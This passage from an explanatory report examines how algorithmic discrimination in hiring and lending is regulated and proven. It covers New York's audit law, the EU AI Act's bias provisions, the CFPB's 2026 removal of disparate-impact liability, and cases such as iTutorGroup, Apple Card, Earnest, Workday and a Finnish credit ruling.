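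The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws still apply. Candidates must receive notice of which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, but the law gives them no right to the reasons for a rejection.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with poor ratios has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't qualify, since rejected candidates could use the published figures in a lawsuit.

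The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. It doesn't prescribe a ratio or require anyone to publish the results, and it too is postponed until December 2027.

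The 2026 amendment makes testing easier. Its new Article 4a allows both providers and organisations that only use a system to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. This must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and can't give other parties access to it, which may be an obstacle for outside auditors. The article doesn't require organisations that only use a system to do this testing, so a bank in that position doesn't have to calculate its approval rates by ethnic group under it.

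### Disparate impact in federal credit rules

In the United States, differences in outcomes between groups matter in court mainly because of the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms one group can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm. A company can defend the practice by showing a business need, but may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. This gives lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

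Regulation B had recognised a version of this doctrine, called the effects test, since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB removed it on 22 April 2026. Under the amended rule, ECOA "does not recognize disparate-impact liability", according to the CFPB's page *12 CFR Part 1002*. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB will stop using disparate-impact analysis under ECOA.

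The CFPB had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

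If the CFPB's reading stands, the bank's ratio of 0.75 would not be enough to show a violation of ECOA. Someone would have to prove that the bank meant to disadvantage the minority, for example by choosing the postcodes because of who lives there. Federal credit rules would still require the bank to send every refused applicant an accurate letter, but those letters don't show whether there is a disparity.

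The change doesn't apply to every decision. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, and Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. Some states also apply it to lending under their own laws.

Another CFPB rule, issued on 1 May 2026, reduces the data available for either kind of check in small-business lending. Lenders no longer have to report their prices or their reasons for refusals, and they record race and ethnicity in less detail.

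### What evidence has counted in discrimination cases

Few cases about discriminatory algorithms have reached a final judgment, so the record is mostly settlements and early rulings. In most of these cases, the key evidence came from comparing outcomes or altering an application rather than from an explanation the company supplied.

In the clearest American example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. One rejected applicant had applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. This was in effect a flip test with a single pair, and it was persuasive without statistics because the rule was so crude. A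 single pair would probably have missed a bias that changes one decision in 50.

Group data can also clear a lender of discrimination. In 2019 several customers complained that Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave men higher credit limits than their wives. New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could also explain its decisions about the people who had complained, citing reasons such as differences in credit history between spouses. Those reasons addressed the individual complaints, but the regulator needed the wider data to assess whether the bank treated women worse.

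Massachusetts used both kinds of evidence against the student lender Earnest. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for disparate impact. The attorney general also alleged that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest settled for $2.5 million in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations. The model's alleged use of college default rates gave the state a specific practice to challenge, but the complaint about that practice depended on its effect on different groups.

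A claimant may not need to know how a model works to start a case. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs. He had not seen how the software worked, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a disparate-impact claim to proceed and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The ruling let the case reach the stage at which a claimant can demand a company's records, but it didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

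Reading a scoring formula can be enough to establish discrimination, as a Finnish case shows. In 2018 the country's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered the case of a man who had been refused credit for an online purchase. The lender's scoring system gave points for sex, first language, age and place of residence, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine. It didn't need to compare approval rates between groups, because the formula used protected attributes themselves and not only proxies for them.
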